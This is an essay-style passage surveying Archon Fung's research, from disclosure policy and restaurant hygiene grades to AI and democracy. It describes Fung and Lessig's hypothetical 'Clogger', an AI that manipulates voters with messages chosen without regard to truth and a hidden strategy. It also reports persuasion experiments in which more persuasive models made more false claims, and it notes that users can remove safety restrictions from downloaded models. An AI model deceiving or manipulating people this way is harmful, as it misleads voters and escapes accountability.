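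This does not show that the grades were useless. In a working-paper version of their study, Ho and colleagues noted that the better methods could miss even a substantial effect. They also did not re-examine the findings about customers and inspection scores, so there is still evidence that diners responded and owners tried to get better grades. Some of the rise in scores, though, could have come from inspectors grading more generously. In earlier work on New York, Ho had found that inspectors differed so much that the grades were unreliable.

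By the standard of *Full Disclosure*, the Los Angeles grades had effects, but nobody has shown that they were effective. This weakens the book's model case, which relied on the Los Angeles study. There is better evidence for the advice to put information where people make decisions. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment in which San Francisco's hygiene scores appeared on Yelp, a restaurant review website. Signs that users intended to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent, and a prominent alert for the worst ones cut them by a further 9 percent. Restaurants with an alert were also less likely to get a second one. The experiment did not measure illness.

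### "Infotopia"

*Full Disclosure* is mostly about how to make a given policy work. In his 2013 article "Infotopia", Fung took up the more political question of who should have to reveal what to whom. He argued that transparency should help citizens control large organizations, especially companies, and that its enthusiasts had concentrated too much on government.

Fung proposed four principles. Information about organizations that affect people's vital interests should be plentiful and public. The more an organization can harm those interests, the more it should have to disclose, so a chemical company should reveal much more than a private person, who usually has little power to harm the public. The information should come in a form that people can use, and society should be arranged so that they can act on it.

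This is a reason to distinguish between policies that *Full Disclosure* grouped together. One of the eighteen policies was publishing the addresses of released sex offenders. Some residents used the addresses to harass offenders, and in a few extreme cases to murder them. Sex offenders can be dangerous, but they don't have a large organization's power to resist such treatment. Campaign finance is harder to classify, because a donor is a private person who may also have a great deal of political power. Fung's principle works best as a starting point, with the burden of justification on whoever wants to expose an individual.

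### The trial in Indonesia and Tanzania

The last of Fung's four principles, that people must be able to act on what they learn, is probably the hardest to satisfy. Fung helped test a program that tried to meet it by combining information with participation. With Jean Arkedis, Jessica Creighton and four other researchers, Fung published the results in 2021 as *Can transparency and accountability programs improve health?*

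The program aimed to improve care for pregnant women and newborn babies. Facilitators gave villagers information about local problems with this care and helped them discuss these problems. The villagers then chose their own actions, such as complaining to a clinic or encouraging women to use its services, and met again to review progress. The researchers had designed the program with local organizations and deliberately left these choices to the villagers. In each country, they randomly assigned 100 communities to the program and compared them with 100 others.

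On average, the program had no statistically significant effect on whether women used health services or on the care they received. Recent mothers were also no more likely to take part in civic life or feel they could influence it. The results were similar in both countries and in the subgroups the researchers had chosen in advance.

Lack of interest does not seem to have been the reason, because people in most communities kept coming to the meetings and most groups tried at least some of their plans. Only a minority achieved a tangible improvement, and very few more than one. For example, a village might persuade a clinic to stay open longer but still lack a trained midwife or a way to reach the clinic at night.

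This is stronger evidence than the studies of Chicago and Porto Alegre could offer, because communities were randomly assigned to the program. It counts heavily against the hope that information and well-run meetings will usually improve public services by themselves. It is a weaker test of empowered participatory governance, because the villagers had no formal authority over health workers or budgets, whereas a Chicago school council could replace the principal. Such authority might have improved the results, but the trial gives no direct evidence of that.

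## How Fung came to write about AI

The villagers in Indonesia and Tanzania had information and well-run meetings but no authority over their clinics. Fung had described a similar gap in online politics years earlier, when many people expected the internet to transform democracy. In *Six Models for the Internet + Politics*, Fung, Russon Gilman and Shkabatur (2013) compared politics to a conveyor belt. Citizens form opinions and join groups, the groups and public opinion put pressure on politicians, and government acts. The three then asked where in this process digital tools would make a difference.

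They doubted the three most ambitious hopes for the internet. The first was that it would make public debate much more equal, but a few sites drew most of the readers, and the leading political bloggers had more elite résumés than newspaper columnists. The second was that volunteers organizing online would replace traditional organizations. Residents can report a pothole through an app, but an organization with equipment and a budget still has to fill it. The third was direct digital democracy. In 2006 the Brazilian city of Belo Horizonte let residents decide online how to spend about $11 million, and 172,938 people voted, nearly 10 percent of the electorate. Few politicians copied it, because most don't want to give up that power.

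Fung and his co-authors expected more from tools that help organizations do what they already want to do, such as exposing corruption, mobilizing supporters or collecting reports from the public. As an example of collecting reports, they gave Ushahidi, which Kenyan bloggers launched in 2008 to map violence after an election. It attracted more than 45,000 users in Kenya, but later versions in other countries drew few people, and the reports they collected rarely led to action. For Kenya's 2010 referendum, activists redesigned Ushahidi to send reports to established monitoring groups and the electoral commission.

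The three predicted that they would probably be wrong for reasons they could not yet imagine. Their main idea, that technology mostly strengthens what organizations already want to do, has held up well. It also implies that technology will strengthen a campaign that wants to mislead people, but they did not develop this point.

### The digital public sphere

In the 2020s Fung and Joshua Cohen, his dissertation advisor, wrote two papers on the digital public sphere, meaning the online settings where people learn about, discuss and act on public matters. *Democracy and the Digital Public Sphere* (2021) sets out standards for a democratic public sphere and applies them to twentieth-century mass media and social media.

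Some of the standards say that each person should have basic liberties such as free speech and association, access to reliable information, and a fair chance to address the public, hear a range of views, and join with others in pursuing shared concerns. Since people can use all of these to lie or bully, Cohen and Fung added standards for how people behave. Participants should care about the truth and the common good, and they should be civil, which includes being ready to give reasons to people who disagree. The internet gave billions of people the chance to speak to a large audience, which few had under mass media, but it also made falsehoods easier to spread.

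Cohen and Fung (2023), in *Democratic responsibility in the digital public sphere*, still saw considerable democratic potential in digital technology, but thought it would go unrealized unless users took more responsibility for how they communicate. They asked citizens to learn to distinguish information from propaganda, including in what they write themselves, and asked companies to reform their platforms and make better design choices. They also opposed government rules that favor some viewpoints over others, which leaves companies and users to do much of the work of dealing with propaganda.

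This asks a lot of users, since checking a political claim usually takes more effort than reading a restaurant grade.

### Clogger

On May 16, 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whether organizations could use language models to get voters to behave in particular ways. Altman said he was concerned that some people might use them to manipulate voters in one-on-one conversations. Fung and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig responded with an essay in The Conversation, which publishes academics' writing for general readers. Fortune (2023) reprinted it on June 2, and Scientific American published their revised version as *How AI Could Take Over Elections*.

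Fung and Lessig imagined a machine called Clogger that a campaign could buy and whose only goal was to make its client win. It would have three advantages over the targeted advertising that campaigns already used. A language model would write messages for each voter individually. Clogger would learn by trial and error which messages changed votes, using reinforcement learning, a technique that had already produced programs able to beat the best human players at chess and Go. It would also talk with each voter throughout the campaign, adjusting to their replies and to what had worked on other people.

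Clogger could also send messages unrelated to politics. It might send an opponent's supporters sports news to bury the opponent's messages, or time advertisements for incontinence products to coincide with those messages. It might manipulate a voter's social media groups so that friends and family seemed to back its client. It would choose messages without regard to whether they were true, and nobody would be able to tell what strategy it was using.

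If one party bought Clogger, the other would need its own machine, which Fung and Lessig called Dogger, and the side with the better machine would win. They did not expect campaigns to hold back voluntarily, because consultants might think it their professional duty to use the best tool available and no candidate would want to be the only one without it.

Fung and Lessig argued that in this case "a machine would have won the election rather than a person". People would still give speeches, cast votes and count them, but the messages that decided the result would have come from a system with no political ideas. The new president could carry out the party's program, although voters might not have chosen the party for that program. Or the president could do whatever the machine predicted would win the next election, and have no agenda except staying in power.

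A skeptic could say that campaigns have always hired people who test slogans without believing them, and nobody says that a pollster won the election. Clogger differs from a pollster partly in degree. A candidate can ask a pollster why a slogan works and refuse to use it, while Clogger's client would know only that the machine was working. The argument is strongest if the machine wins votes in ways unrelated to what the candidate would do in office, and weaker if it mostly gives people reasons to support the candidate's policies.

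Fung and Lessig's first remedy was privacy law, since Clogger would need personal data to choose its targets, write to them and track them. They also wanted election regulators to consider banning or strictly limiting such machines. Many legal scholars think the US Constitution's protection of free speech rules this out, but Fung and Lessig saw no reason to extend that protection automatically to a machine's output. They regarded labels as a smaller and legally safer step. The basic label would identify a message as written by AI and name the campaign that paid for it. A stronger one would add that Clogger sent the message because it predicted a 0.0002 percent increase in the recipient's chance of voting for the client.

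### Can AI move that many votes?

When Fung and Lessig wrote, there was little evidence about how well AI could persuade voters. The first very large experiments came out in December 2025. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by nearly 12 points compared with a control group.

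In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether conversations with AI could change people's views of candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and of a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics. They reported that three to five rounds of conversation had larger effects than political advertising usually does. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

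These results support Fung and Lessig's general worry but not all the details of Clogger. Tailoring messages to each person mattered much less than they expected. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about participants' opinions and backgrounds, and trained some models to use it, but personalization added only 0.43 points on average. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them many relevant facts, or what looked like facts. Better privacy law would therefore weaken the messages less than the essay suggests, but it would still make it harder for a campaign to find and follow the right voters.

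The evidence on learning from feedback is mixed. In the same experiments, the researchers used more than 56,000 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to the effect of the open models but only about 0.6 points to that of the leading commercial models. This method is much simpler than Clogger's, because the system did not keep learning from the people it was talking to. A chess program can learn from the result of each game, but ballots are secret, so Clogger would have to learn from substitutes such as polls, donations and what people say they will do.

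The prediction about truth was partly right. Models can often distinguish true claims from false ones, and 81 percent of the claims in the 2025 British experiments were accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the conditions the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, about 30 percent of claims were false.

AI can now also beat skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared it with professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. Its advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while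 debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

People in these conversations could barely tell when they were hearing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with listeners' sense that the persuader had made things up (r = 0.05). This is a serious problem for Cohen and Fung's hope that citizens will distinguish information from propaganda, and it suggests that the accuracy of political chatbots depends mainly on the people who build and deploy them.

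#### One conversation and a whole campaign

Clogger would talk to voters for months, while the experiments measured the effect of a single conversation. That effect fades. In the 2025 British study, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and that the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

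A real campaign could contact people again before the effect wore off, or wait until the week of the election. The effects of repeated conversations might add up, or people might get bored and stop replying. Experiments with one conversation cannot show which is more likely.

Getting people to have the conversation may be harder than persuading them. Participants in these studies were paid, and the conversations in the 2026 study typically lasted 14 minutes. Suppose a campaign held one with a tenth of all voters and, generously, that each point of change in opinion moved vote share by a point. An effect of 12.9 points would then shift vote share by about 1.3 points the next day and 0.2 points several months later. The first figure would matter in a state like Wisconsin, where less than one point separated the presidential candidates in 2024. But views of presidential candidates are harder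 to change than views on most policies, and reaching a tenth of voters this way would be very difficult.

Changing people's opinions is also different from changing what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults whether they wanted to sign a real petition with their name and email address. Talking to AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Of the approaches tested, giving people information about the issue changed their opinions most but was the least effective at getting them to sign.

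The effect on signing was mostly among people who already supported the cause. If voting works the same way, AI may be more useful for getting supporters to the polls than for converting opponents. Higher turnout among supporters could still decide an election, but it would weaken the claim that a machine had won it, because those people would be voting for the side they already preferred.

Hackenburg and his co-authors cite reports that some campaigns already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. Before the 2026 midterms, The Fulcrum predicted that AI would play a tactical role, perhaps by helping supporters write personal messages to their friends. We cannot tell from the November results whether such messages changed many votes, because a candidate who used AI might have won without it. To find out, a campaign would have to contact randomly chosen voters and compare them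 with voters it had not contacted. It could check turnout in public records but would need surveys to learn how people voted.

The evidence so far shows that AI can persuade people who agree to talk to it, but not that it can decide a national election in the way Fung and Lessig feared.

It also casts doubt on labels as a remedy. Fung and Lessig did not connect their proposal to *Full Disclosure*, but an AI label is close to the book's idea of targeted transparency. Under the book's action cycle, a label reduces manipulation only if readers respond to it and campaigns notice their response. Hackenburg and his co-authors cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and Lin and colleagues' participants changed their views despite knowing what the AI was trying to do. Labels may still be worthwhile, since Fung and Lessig also thought that voters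 simply deserve to know when they are talking to a bot.

### From campaigns to institutions

Fung's newest academic work on AI covers more than campaigns. In May, he and his co-authors posted a chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (Flanigan, Foos and colleagues, 2026), that borrows an approach from labor economics. It divides political work into tasks and examines which ones AI can take over, which it can help people do better, and which it leaves unchanged.

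Campaigns can use AI to write material faster and to persuade better than traditional methods do. Election offices use it much less, and mostly for back-office work, because a made-up answer about where or when to vote could keep someone from voting. Protest movements can use AI to mobilize people under hostile governments. For public deliberation, the chapter covers vTaiwan, an online consultation process in Taiwan, and Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that people with different views might all accept.

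Fung and his co-authors concluded that AI's effects on democracy will depend on how organizations adopt it, how they compete, how governments regulate it and what political leaders do, as well as on what the technology can do. This is close to the argument about the internet in the 2013 paper.

The Ash Center's other work on AI is similarly practical. According to the center's *Democracy and AI* page, the Nonviolent Action Lab held a meeting in December 2025 on how AI could help pro-democracy movements. The Allen Lab has studied how Massachusetts towns use technology to involve residents, and whether AI models act on the moral concerns they express. The center has also published commentary on a new California law meant to make the state's public deliberation program last.

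### Who chooses what kind of AI to build?

In July 2026 Fung and Stephen Richer interviewed Bruce Schneier, a security technologist and fellow at the Ash Center, for the center's podcast episode *An Optimistic Take on AI and Democracy*. Schneier sees AI as a tool that increases the power of whoever uses it, and gave examples of people using it well. In 2024, Takahiro Anno ran for governor of Tokyo with an AI system that answered voters' questions around the clock, and came fifth out of more than fifty candidates. He has since won a seat in parliament and founded a party that uses AI to collect voters' ideas. His campaign chatbot was also a form of persuasion, but voters started the conversation and could see who was behind it.

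Fung thought that the biggest democratic decision about AI was what kind to build. He said that, roughly speaking, the main American companies were pursuing superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, while China was concentrating on practical uses such as faster pizza delivery. He preferred technology that helps each person do what they want to do better, as a bicycle does. He denied that AI must take one particular form, and objected that the American public has no real say in the choice.

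Fung described the pursuit of superintelligence as the main US direction, "setting Apple aside". Apple is one of his consulting clients, according to a Harvard Kennedy School disclosure that does not describe the work. An innocent explanation for the remark is that Schneier had said earlier in the episode that Apple was building a model to run on phones, which is closer to the kind of AI Fung prefers. Still, listeners had reason to want to know about the consulting.

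Schneier agreed that the public lacked a say but blamed money in politics and other structural problems. In his view, many fears about AI are really fears about capitalism. The same AI medical assistant could give each doctor more time with patients or let the owner of a practice fire most of the doctors. Fung replied that he saw "an imagination problem", meaning people had not thought enough about what else AI could be.

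Schneier's example of Apertus, a language model that Swiss universities built with public money, gives some support to both explanations. It shows that a different kind of AI is possible, as Fung wanted people to see. But Schneier put it about a year behind the most advanced models, and catching up would take money for computers as well as imagination. Fung did not say how the public should make the choice. Empowered participatory governance seems a natural place for him to look, but its best-known cases involve local problems that residents know well, such as a drug house or an unpaved street. It is not obvious how to adapt it to a decision about the direction of a global industry.

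Fung runs two AI models with publicly available weights, Qwen and Gemma, on his laptop, and has used local models to write versions of 1980s video games such as Centipede. He does this partly to learn firsthand what AI can and cannot do.

The same convenience makes safety rules hard to enforce. Schneier pointed out that people who download a model can remove many of the restrictions companies place on it. Fung said he did not know whether, within a year, someone could ask a model on a laptop to hack into a hospital or help make a virus. If so, he thought such models would be extremely hard to regulate, because everyone would have one.

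The persuasion research gives this worry some support. In the 2025 experiments, an open model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o once a second model helped it choose its replies. That second model was a version of GPT-4o, which runs on OpenAI's servers, so the setup still depended on a large company. Governments can also require developers to test a model before they publish its weights, but there is no practical way to take the weights back once people have downloaded them.
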